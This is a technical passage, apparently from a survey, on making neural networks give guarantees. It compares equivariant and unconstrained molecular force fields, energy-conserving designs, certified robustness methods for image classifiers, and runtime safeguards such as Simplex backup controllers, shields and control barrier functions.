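The order was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations. They also tried a soft constraint, adding a penalty for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. Processing the copies made each training step take six times as much computation, but γ stayed at about 0.14.

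A larger study at Meta suggests the opposite. In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained AllScAIP, a transformer without built-in rotational symmetry, on up to 102 million molecular structures. To test for equivariance, they rotated 1,000 test structures and compared the forces predicted for them with the original predictions rotated the same way. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match exactly, was 0.68 before training and 0.9999 afterwards. UMA, a leading equivariant model, also scored 0.9999.

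Qu and colleagues also removed two optional inputs that describe angles and distances. With 4 million training structures, removing them raised the energy error by 8% and the force error by 10%. With 102 million, it lowered the energy error by 4% and raised the force error by 3%, and the network ran about 3.6 times as fast. Compared with an equivariant eSEN model trained on the same large dataset, AllScAIP had a 24% lower energy error but a 10% higher force error.

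The two studies of molecules differ in their methods as well as their conclusions. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because training became unstable, so their unconstrained network was a simpler design. Their largest models also had to fit on a single GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. Qu and colleagues used a transformer in which every atom can exchange information with every other atom, which helps with large molecules whether or not the network is equivariant. Removing the extra inputs did not test equivariance, because AllScAIP had no built-in rotational symmetry with or without them.

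The results suggest that built-in symmetry helps at small and moderate scale, and that a good unconstrained network can roughly match an equivariant one with enough data. No study here compares equivariant and ordinary versions of the same transformer at the largest scale.

Two models can be equally accurate without offering the same guarantee. An equivariant architecture guarantees equivariance for every molecule, whereas a similarity of 0.9999 is an average over structures from the same dataset as the training examples and may not hold for an unusual molecule.

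### Energy that cannot drift

Qu and colleagues built energy conservation into their network's architecture but relied on training to teach it how to handle rotation. The energy of an isolated system stays constant, and a network can guarantee this if it predicts an energy and software then calculates the motion from that prediction.

A Hamiltonian network takes the positions q and momenta p of a system and outputs a single number H(q, p), which plays the role of the total energy. Software differentiates H and moves the system according to

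q′ = ∂H/∂p and p′ = −∂H/∂q,

where a prime means the rate of change over time. By the chain rule, H then changes at the rate

(∂H/∂q)·(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)·(∂H/∂q) = 0.

The two terms cancel for any differentiable H, and so for any weights. Since H's rate of change is always zero, H stays constant over a sequence of any length. Simulations advance in finite steps, which cause small fluctuations in H. The conserved quantity is the network's own H, which may differ from the system's true energy.

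Force fields for molecules use the same idea. A network predicts the potential energy V from the positions of the atoms, and the force on each atom is the negative derivative of V with respect to its position. The work done by these forces along a path from A to B is V(A) − V(B). A closed loop starts and ends at the same point, so the total work around it is zero. Forces with this property are called conservative.

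*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) reports that calculating the derivative makes each prediction take two to three times as much computation. Some recent models avoid this extra computation by predicting the forces directly. Their forces can be accurate, but nothing guarantees that the work around a loop is zero.

For example, a spring pulls a body towards the origin with force (−x, −y), and the body circles at a radius of 1 with a total energy of 1. If a network predicts this force with an error of 0.01·(−y, x), the error is 1% as large as the correct force and points along the direction of motion. The network would score well on a test of force accuracy, but the body would gain 2π × 0.01, or about 6% of its original energy, on the first lap and keep gaining energy after that.

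### Simulations with learned conservation

Bigi and colleagues tested the effect on liquid water with two versions of a network called PET, one conservative and one that predicts forces directly. With the conservative version, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. With the other, it rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Molecular simulations cover very short times, but at a constant rate the water would still heat up by 700 degrees in 100 picoseconds. ORB, a general-purpose model that also predicts forces directly, heated the water about ten times as fast, although it had not been trained on this water dataset.

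The direct version's force error was also about 28% higher than the conservative version's when both were trained on energies and forces.

A thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds to control the temperature, can remove the extra heat. However, a thermostat strong enough to keep the water within 0.1 degrees of its target made molecules move through the liquid about five times more slowly. Simulations must then run longer, which cancels the time saved by predicting forces directly. A gentler type of thermostat, which adjusts all the atoms together, kept the average temperature within about 1 degree of the target with ORB, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) likewise concludes that direct prediction limits simulations to times too short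 for realistic use.

Conservation is harder to teach through training than rotation is. Developers can rotate a training example, but conservation depends on how the forces change as each atom moves. Computing a penalty for violating it would take about three evaluations per atom, or 3,000 for a system of 1,000 atoms, unless developers use an approximation. Bigi and colleagues expect the problem to become less severe as datasets grow, because the correct forces are conservative and more accurate models come closer to them.

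Direct prediction also has legitimate uses. In seven tests by Qu and colleagues that measure energies without running a simulation, the direct version of AllScAIP had a better average rank than the conservative one, 3.4 against 4.1. Bigi and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. Developers can train on direct forces first and then fine-tune the network to predict an energy whose derivatives give the forces. During a simulation, the direct forces can drive most steps, with a correction from the conservative forces every eighth step. This took about 20% longer than using direct forces alone, and the results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation. Tests support this agreement but do not guarantee it, because the combination is not conservative by design.

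In simulations of seven large molecules, the energy drifted by 0.0043 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom per picosecond with the fully conservative version of AllScAIP, compared with 0.0015 with UMA. Heating at 7 degrees per picosecond adds about 0.9 meV of kinetic energy per atom every picosecond, about 200 times the AllScAIP drift, although the systems are different.

### A gap in the proof

The proof of conservation assumes that V has no jumps, but some designs have them. Many networks save time by using only each atom's k nearest neighbours. When one neighbour replaces another, the predicted energy can jump, and the derivative does not include the jump. Suppose V is 0 on one side of a line and 0.1 on the other. The force is zero on both sides, so a particle crosses from the first side to the second without slowing down, and its total energy rises by 0.1.

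*From Evaluation to Design* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the abrupt neighbour list with a gradual one. It ranks a neighbour at distance d by summing sigmoid((d − d′)/d₀) over the distances d′ of all the neighbours, where d₀ sets how gradual the ranking is. A neighbour's influence fades smoothly to zero as its rank approaches k. The conservative version of AllScAIP uses this method.

A learned energy function can be smooth and still contain false dips and bumps. A simulation that uses it will conserve energy but move the atoms incorrectly. Liu and colleagues look for such errors by stretching and compressing bonds in 485 molecules and comparing the predicted forces with quantum-mechanical calculations, because a model can have these errors and still have a low average error on ordinary test data.

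### False assumptions and changed requirements

An architecture enforces a false assumption as strictly as a true one. In the task that Brehmer and colleagues used, objects fall under gravity, so the network needs the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene. Suppose designers build an equivariant network without this input. A ball at rest looks the same after every rotation about its centre, so its predicted movement must also stay the same. Only zero movement is unchanged by every rotation, so the network predicts that the ball will hover in mid-air, whatever its weights.

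More data cannot correct the equivariant network's prediction, but with a soft constraint, enough examples of falling balls could outweigh the penalty. The equivariant network's error would show up as a high training loss only if the training data included falling objects.

A Hamiltonian network has the same difficulty with friction. For the coasting vehicle from the discussion of physics-informed losses, the speed v follows v′ = −0.5v. If the vehicle has a mass of 1, its momentum p equals v, so the equations require ∂H/∂p = p and ∂H/∂q = 0.5p. The first equation makes H equal to p²/2 plus a term that depends only on q, so ∂H/∂q cannot depend on p. No H satisfies both equations, so designers have to add a separate term for friction, which removes the guarantee that H stays constant.

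A changed requirement can make an architecture obsolete even if its assumptions were correct. To match the vehicle's actual stopping distance, engineers might replace the limit x with √x. They would then change x·sigmoid(g(x)) to √x·sigmoid(g(x)) and retrain g. The network with Lipschitz constant 1 would still be safe, but at a distance of 0.25 it could never exceed a speed of 0.25, although the new limit is 0.5. No Lipschitz constant can match the new limit, because √x is infinitely steep at zero, so engineers would have to replace that design.

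Sometimes designers can extend an architecture without losing its guarantee. *EquiFiLM* (2026) describes a force field that also takes the system's total electric charge as an input. The charge affects only the network's non-directional features, and the forces are still derivatives of a predicted energy, so the proof of energy conservation still applies. In simulations of 324 atoms lasting 1.5 picoseconds, the energy drifted by 0.004 meV per atom at a charge within the training range and by 0.010 meV per atom at a charge outside it. The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, so the energy the network predicts and conserves at the charge outside the training range could still be wrong.

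## The methods compared on robust image classification

Researchers have measured most of these methods against the same requirement, that a small change to an image must not change the label the network gives it. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1.

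### Three kinds of accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has searched for a change of size up to ε that would cause an error. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change of size up to ε can cause an error.

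Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. An attack changes the predicted label of 30 of those 90, and a verifier proves robustness for 45. Nobody knows whether the other 15 are robust, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a better verifier could raise the lower one. Most published figures for accuracy under attack come from AutoAttack, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes as widely used for leaderboards.

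A certificate for a single image guarantees only that the network gives the same label throughout the certified region. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a network that is confidently wrong about the image stays wrong throughout that region. Researchers can check whether the label is correct on a test set, but not in use, when the correct label is unknown.

### Two ways to measure a change

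The ℓ∞ size of a change to an image is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 allows all 3,072 values in an image to change by up to two steps out of 255. Changing every value by two steps moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 2/255 × √3072, or about 0.435. An ℓ2 limit of 36/255, about 0.141, rules that out but allows one value to change by 36 steps if the others stay the same. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so 70% certified accuracy under one does not show that a network is better than one with 65% under the other.

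Researchers can convert a certificate from one measure to the other, but the conversion loses part of the guarantee. An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ change up to 108/255 ÷ √3072, or about 1.95/255. This converted figure is only a lower limit, because the ℓ2 certificate also covers many changes outside the ℓ∞ requirement. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that such conversions have still given randomised smoothing some of the best ℓ∞ results.

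### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can produce ℓ2 certificates for classifiers of any size or architecture. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the label with the most votes. The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ. The certificate applies to the result of the vote, not to the classifier on its own.

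Let p be the probability that the classifier labels a noisy copy "cat", and suppose that someone moves the image a distance r. The derivation uses only the value of p, not which noisy images the classifier labels "cat", so it has to assume the worst case.

Let t be the distance that the noise carries a copy in the direction of the move. Moving the image multiplies the probability density of each noisy copy by

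exp((r·t − r²/2)/σ²),

which is smallest for copies with low t. In the worst case, the classifier therefore says "cat" for exactly the copies with the lowest t, because these lose the most probability. Before the move, t follows a bell curve centred on zero, so these are the copies with t ≤ σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The move raises t by r on average, so the probability of "cat" becomes

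Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above 1/2. Since Φ(0) = 1/2, the condition is

r < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

No larger radius can follow from p alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary between its labels is exactly the worst case. The derivation also shows that the score σ·Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most r when the image moves by r, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Smoothing therefore gives the kind of bound that a Lipschitz-bounded architecture has by design, but it requires estimating the score by sampling.

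The system counts the votes and calculates a lower bound on p, allowing a small chance, often 0.1%, that the bound is too high. A separate, smaller batch of copies chooses the label beforehand, so the votes that choose the label are not also used to calculate the bound. The table shows the results for σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies | Votes for "cat" | Lower bound on p | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
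| 100 | 90 | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

In the second row, Φ⁻¹(0.890) is about 1.227, and half of that gives the radius, 0.61. If p were known to be exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.64. When all n votes agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), the same formula as for n tests without a failure. In that case, using ten times as many copies raises the radius only from 1.60 to 1.91. If the lower bound is 1/2 or less, the system issues no certificate.

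More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. To certify a radius of 1 with σ = 0.5, the label must receive 97.7% of the votes. With σ = 1, 84.1% is enough, but the typical noise is as large as the whole range from black to white. Developers can train the classifier on noisy images or first clean the images with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise.

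*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) criticises smoothing for needing thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image. At 10,000 runs per image, the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take 100 million runs. Most studies therefore test at most 1,000 images. With 1,000 images, the margin of error is about three percentage points when certified accuracy is near 50%.

Hu and colleagues, who developed a rival method, also argue that even a 0.1% chance of error is unacceptable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes significantly more copies. This objection is weaker because, when all votes agree, cutting the chance of error to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius.

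### Results on CIFAR-10

The table compares adversarial training, which improves robustness without proving it, with certified training and Lipschitz-bounded architectures, which both give proofs. The first row comes from *Robust Alignment* (2026) and the second from *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. The certified-training figures come from Ladner and colleagues. For the Lipschitz-bounded architectures, the SortNet figures come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and the LipNeXt figures from Hu and colleagues.

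| Method | Allowed change | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with the change | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, small network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 81.1% | 50.1%, attacked | None |
| Adversarial training, range of networks | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82–94% | 27–64%, attacked | Varies |
| Certified training (MTL-IBP) | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0%, certified | None |
| Certified training (MTL-IBP) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5%, certified | None |
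| SortNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 67.7% | 56.9%, certified | None |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | ℓ2, 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2%, certified | None |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7%, certified | Generated images |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8%, certified | Generated images |

Some adversarially trained networks do better than this range. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 70.69% under attack for a 2023 network from the RobustBench leaderboard.

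At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the MTL-IBP network has higher standard and certified accuracy than two newer certified-training methods. AD-CERT reaches 79.2% standard and 65.1% certified accuracy, and CC-Dist reaches 81.6% and 64.6%. Both newer methods use distillation, in which a network learns partly by imitating a "teacher" network, in this case one trained adversarially.

The same network is also well ahead of SortNet at 2/255. At 8/255 the order reverses. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders at that radius, so the 35.5% in the table is not the best certified accuracy there.

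LipNeXt needed the generated images to benefit from its size. Without them, enlarging it further raised its standard accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy, because the network overfitted the small training set. Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz-bounded networks, so their results don't show whether it is more accurate than smoothing.

### Proofs that run out of time

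The MTL-IBP figures come from a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition. The benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes.

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
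| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, as if every unfinished proof had succeeded. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 timed out, using about 832 hours of computation without producing an answer. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points below the ordinary network's, but the wide network may be more robust, since the verifier left too many images undecided to tell.

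The designer chose 60 of these problems for the competition, ten per network. Of the 60, 18 had timed out and 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds.

Longer time limits for verification may not be worth the extra computation. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) lowered the limit for CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the same training settings still performed best. The researchers recommend developing networks that verifiers can check with little computation.

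Kaulen and colleagues also found that published results in this field are too optimistic, because researchers commonly use the test images to choose their training settings. When the team set aside a fifth of the training images for this purpose instead, the results were worse for every method, though having fewer images to train on may explain part of the drop. At a radius of 8/255, careful tuning brought the original interval-bound training close to its successors, so several years of new methods have made little difference there.

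### The price of a proof

At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the small adversarially trained network has 81.1% standard accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the MTL-IBP network. The architectures differ, so the 24-point gap is only a rough measure of how much more accuracy MTL-IBP training loses. Both networks give up some accuracy for robustness, since an ordinary reference network in *VanillaBench* reaches 99.44%.

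The gap comes mostly from MTL-IBP training, which gives up accuracy to make the network easy to bound, rather than from a weak verifier. At 8/255, α,β-CROWN settled all but 1.34% of the images, so the MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy can't exceed 36.8%. The adversarially trained network kept 50.1% accuracy under attack and may well be more robust, but nobody has proved it.

The loss of standard accuracy also depends heavily on the radius. When the radius grows from 2/255 to 8/255, the standard accuracy of the MTL-IBP networks falls by 26 points. LipNeXt's standard accuracy of 92.7% isn't directly comparable, because its certificates cover a different set of changes. Its certified accuracy of 55.8% at 108/255 still holds for ℓ∞ changes up to 1.95/255. The MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at a slightly larger ℓ∞ radius, but its standard accuracy is nine points lower than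 LipNeXt's.

Computation is the other part of the price.

| Method | Guarantee for an image | Work to check one image |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | A series of attacks |
| Certified training and proof | Certain, if the verifier is correct | From a few seconds to over 1,000 seconds |
| Lipschitz-bounded architecture | Certain, apart from rounding errors | One run |
| Randomised smoothing | Holds except for a chosen chance of error | Thousands to tens of thousands of runs |

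A Lipschitz-bounded network can certify each new image as it arrives, and smoothing can too if the system has time for the extra runs. A proof that takes minutes is practical only for images collected in advance.

The Lipschitz-bounded network can be certified with little computation, but this restricts its design. Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no Lipschitz constant because of the same multiplications that make transformers hard to verify. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some of the values sideways or up and down, without using attention or convolution.

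### ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the usual choice for Lipschitz-bounded networks, and a radius of 1, which is common in studies of smoothing.

| Network | Weights | ℓ2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
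| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Network size helped much more at the larger radius. LipNeXt has 23 times as many weights as BRONet but certifies only half a percentage point more images at 36/255, though it used no generated images. Even the best network here certifies fewer than half of the test images at a radius that allows only a tiny change.

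### Small pixel changes and real failures

These radii are small compared with everyday changes to an image. If brighter light raises every colour value by a tenth of its range, the ℓ∞ change is more than three times 8/255. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ2 change is about 5.5, or 13 times 108/255. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black value white where a dark area meets a light one, an ℓ∞ change about 32 times the 8/255 limit. No certificate in the tables covers this shift, though a person would hardly notice it.

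Random disturbances also seldom cause the harmful changes that the certificates do cover unless the disturbance is large, although attackers can compute these changes with little computation, as Brau and colleagues explain. The guarantees are therefore most relevant when someone can alter the image slightly before it reaches the network. These figures don't measure whether a pedestrian detector fails in fog or misses a person in an unusual pose.

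Engineers can write specifications for more realistic changes, but the proofs are still limited. One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues covers tiny camera movements inside a room, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks the generator and the classifier together. This allows larger and more natural changes than those permitted by a limit on each pixel. However, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so its value depends on how closely they resemble real slanted handwriting.

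## Networks wrapped in a verified table, monitor or backup controller

The certified image classifiers lost accuracy because the proof had to cover the network itself. Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and wrap it in a simpler component, such as a table of corrections, a filter for unsafe actions or a backup controller. The guarantee then covers the combined system, and it holds only if the simpler component catches every dangerous case.

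### Safety Nets

A Safety Net starts from a table that gives the right answer at every point of a finite grid, as the ACAS Xu table does. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table, run it on every grid point and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In use, the system checks the stored answers first and runs the network only if there is none for the input.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems. HCAS issues turning advisories, and VCAS issues advisories to climb or descend.

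| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers, with 100 units each | 3 | 5 |
| Training time, all networks | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Grid points reproduced correctly | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored, all networks | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
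| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

These designs came from a comparison of 120 combinations of settings, with five training runs for each. The settings were three activation functions (ReLU and two variants, LeakyReLU and GELU), two to seven hidden layers, 25 to 200 units per layer, and two training targets. ReLU produced the fewest errors, and three to five hidden layers worked best. Beyond 50 to 100 units per layer, the typical result barely improved, but results varied more between training runs. Small networks made far fewer errors when they learned only which advisory was best, instead of the score of every advisory.

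Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs, which is about 860 and 18 times as much. However, the 4 GiB is for a much larger table than the ones they reproduced. HCAS, for instance, fixes the speeds of both aircraft, and a grid over the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion points per network. The two tables in the study have 2.2 million and 36.5 million points. At one byte per advisory, they would take about 2.1 and 35 MiB, less than the Safety Nets that replace them.

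A more compact store would shrink the VCAS system to an estimated 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the plain table to about 17 MiB. The study therefore shows that the method produces a correct system, but not that it saves memory. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating the sizes they report as estimates for a certified ACAS X.

### Between the grid points

The exhaustive check covers only the grid points, but real distances and angles usually fall between them. The system therefore rounds each input to the nearest grid point. In HCAS, neighbouring grid angles are 9 degrees apart, and neighbouring grid distances are 8,000 feet apart at the far end of the range.

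The original table-based systems interpolate the scores instead of rounding the input to the nearest grid point, and this can change the advisory. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 10 at one grid point and 2 at the next, while "weak left" scores 9 at both. For an input 40% of the way between them, interpolation gives "clear of conflict" a score of 6.8, so the system advises "weak left". With rounding, the system would use the scores at the first point and advise "clear of conflict".

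Rounding can also break a requirement that holds at every grid point. The small vehicle network obeys the speed limit at 21 distances spaced 0.05 apart, so its store would be empty. Rounding also avoids the faulty spike, because a distance of 0.52 becomes 0.50. But a distance of 0.03 becomes 0.05, where the network's speed is 0.04, which exceeds the limit of 0.03 at the vehicle's actual distance. Always rounding distances down would prevent this.

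An earlier version of the method proved that the network agreed with the table over whole regions. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) divided the input space into boxes with grid points at their corners. A verifier checked that every advisory the network could give inside a box matched the table's advisory at one of the corners. In 87% of the boxes, the table had the same advisory at every corner, so the network had to give that one. In the others, it could give any of the corners' advisories anywhere in the box. The system used the table in every box where the proof failed.

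Verifying the boxes took much more computation than checking points. A fast, incomplete verifier needed about 15 minutes, and slower tools then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it had left undecided. Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft speeds, which left 304,000 boxes. Variable speeds would raise that to about 37 million, and the slower tools would need eight to ten months at the same pace, though today's verifiers are faster.

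### Whether a Safety Net is safe "by design"

A Safety Net's guarantee covers only the weights that were checked, although Christensen and colleagues call their method "Safety-by-Design" and describe the result as correct by construction. Monotone and equivariant networks keep their guarantees for every setting of the weights. After retraining, the network may be wrong at grid points that are not in the store, so engineers must repeat the whole check. The network must also give the same answers on the aircraft's computer as it did during the check, because a difference in rounding could change the advisory where two scores are nearly equal.

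Still, a Safety Net can always be constructed, whereas an ordinary post-training proof may fail. A less accurate network only needs a larger store, which would hold the complete table if the network were wrong everywhere. The construction guarantees only agreement with the table, so any mistake in the table remains.

### Switching to a backup controller

Few tasks have a table of right answers, but many have a simple safe action, such as braking. The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, with a verified backup controller and a monitor that switches between the two. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

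The backup controller doesn't have to do the network's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating "capability" from "authority", since the network proposes actions but controls the vehicle only while the monitor allows it. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after the network is retrained.

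The monitor must switch while recovery is still possible. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all the safety constraints. The recoverable states are a smaller set, R, from which the backup can keep the system safe:

if the state is in R and the backup takes over, every later state is also in R.

Suppose a vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so R contains the states in which the distance d to the obstacle is at least v²/10. At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 10 metres.

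Suppose also that the monitor decides every 0.2 seconds whether to switch to the backup. The vehicle is 11.5 metres from the obstacle, and the network's command would hold its speed at 10 m/s. The current state is recoverable, but 0.2 seconds later the vehicle would be only 9.5 metres away, too close to stop in time. The monitor must switch now, and the backup stops the vehicle 1.5 metres short of the obstacle. If it switched one step later, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 2.2 m/s.

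To check the next state, the monitor must predict what the network's action will do. A simpler monitor avoids this by shrinking R by the largest change that could happen in one step, whatever the network proposes. It is just as safe but interrupts the network more often. If the vehicle can reach 15 m/s and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the margin is 4.2 metres. At 10 m/s, the simpler monitor takes over at any distance below 14.2 metres, while the predictive one lets the network hold that speed until the distance falls to 12 metres.

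### Finding the switching condition and switching back

Engineers can calculate R by hand for a braking vehicle, but doing so is much harder for a system with many interacting parts. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture* (2022) derives the switching condition automatically from a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones. In experiments on a realistic model of a microgrid, a small local power grid, the combined system met the specified safety properties even when an attacker altered the neural controller's inputs. It switched to the backup only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, so the neural controller lost little operating time to unnecessary caution.

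*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that needs no verified backup controller. The system checks proposed commands during use and relies only on those that pass, so the backup can also be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

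These checks take time on the vehicle's computer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) contrasts them with switching conditions calculated in advance, which need very little computation in use but can be too cautious. If a runtime check does not finish in time, the system falls back on stored commands known to be safe.

In the traditional design, once the backup takes over, it keeps control permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues added a way to return control to the network and to retrain it on the situations where it failed. They applied this to a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. In the microgrid experiments, the same kind of retraining prevented later violations by the neural controller.

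If the backup returns control too early, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and make the system unstable, even if each is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore sets a dwell time, a minimum period for which the backup must stay in control.

### Shields and control barrier functions

A shield leaves the network in control but blocks its unsafe actions. It works best with a short list of actions, such as accelerating at 2 m/s², holding speed and braking. If the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and is 12.1 metres from the obstacle, holding its speed for 0.2 seconds leaves 10.1 metres, just enough to stop. Accelerating would leave 10.06 metres, but the vehicle would then need 10.8 metres to stop. The shield therefore blocks acceleration and lets the network choose between holding speed and braking.

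A control barrier function does the same for actions that can take any value. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. The filter allows an action only if

h′ ≥ −αh,

where h′ is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it. If the condition always holds, then after time t the value of h is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never becomes negative.

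For the braking vehicle, h = d − v²/10 is the distance to spare after a full stop. If u is the acceleration, then h′ = −v − vu/5, and the condition becomes

u ≤ 5·(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter gives these limits:

| Distance | Distance to spare, h | Largest acceleration allowed | Result if the network proposes 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² | Accelerates at 1 m/s² |
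| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | Holds its speed |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² | Brakes at half strength |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | Brakes at full strength |

The filter changes the action as little as possible, like the projection layers described earlier, but it calculates its limit from the vehicle's motion. It also starts braking earlier and more gently than the Simplex monitor, which lets the network hold its speed until 12 metres and then brakes at full strength. A larger α delays the intervention. With α = 5, the vehicle may hold its speed until 12 metres but must then brake much harder.

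The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the vehicle. If a wet road halves the braking strength to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so at 15 metres it can no longer avoid the obstacle. The inequality also assumes continuous control, so a computer that updates the action every 0.2 seconds needs an extra margin. Such filters can also chatter, switching rapidly between intervening and not intervening.

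### Trusting the guard instead of the network

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give a general argument for guards in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They contrast two ways to assure a system that contains a network. The "trustworthiness" perspective relies on making the network itself reliable through training, analysis and restrictions. Their own "dependability" perspective places as little trust in the network as possible.

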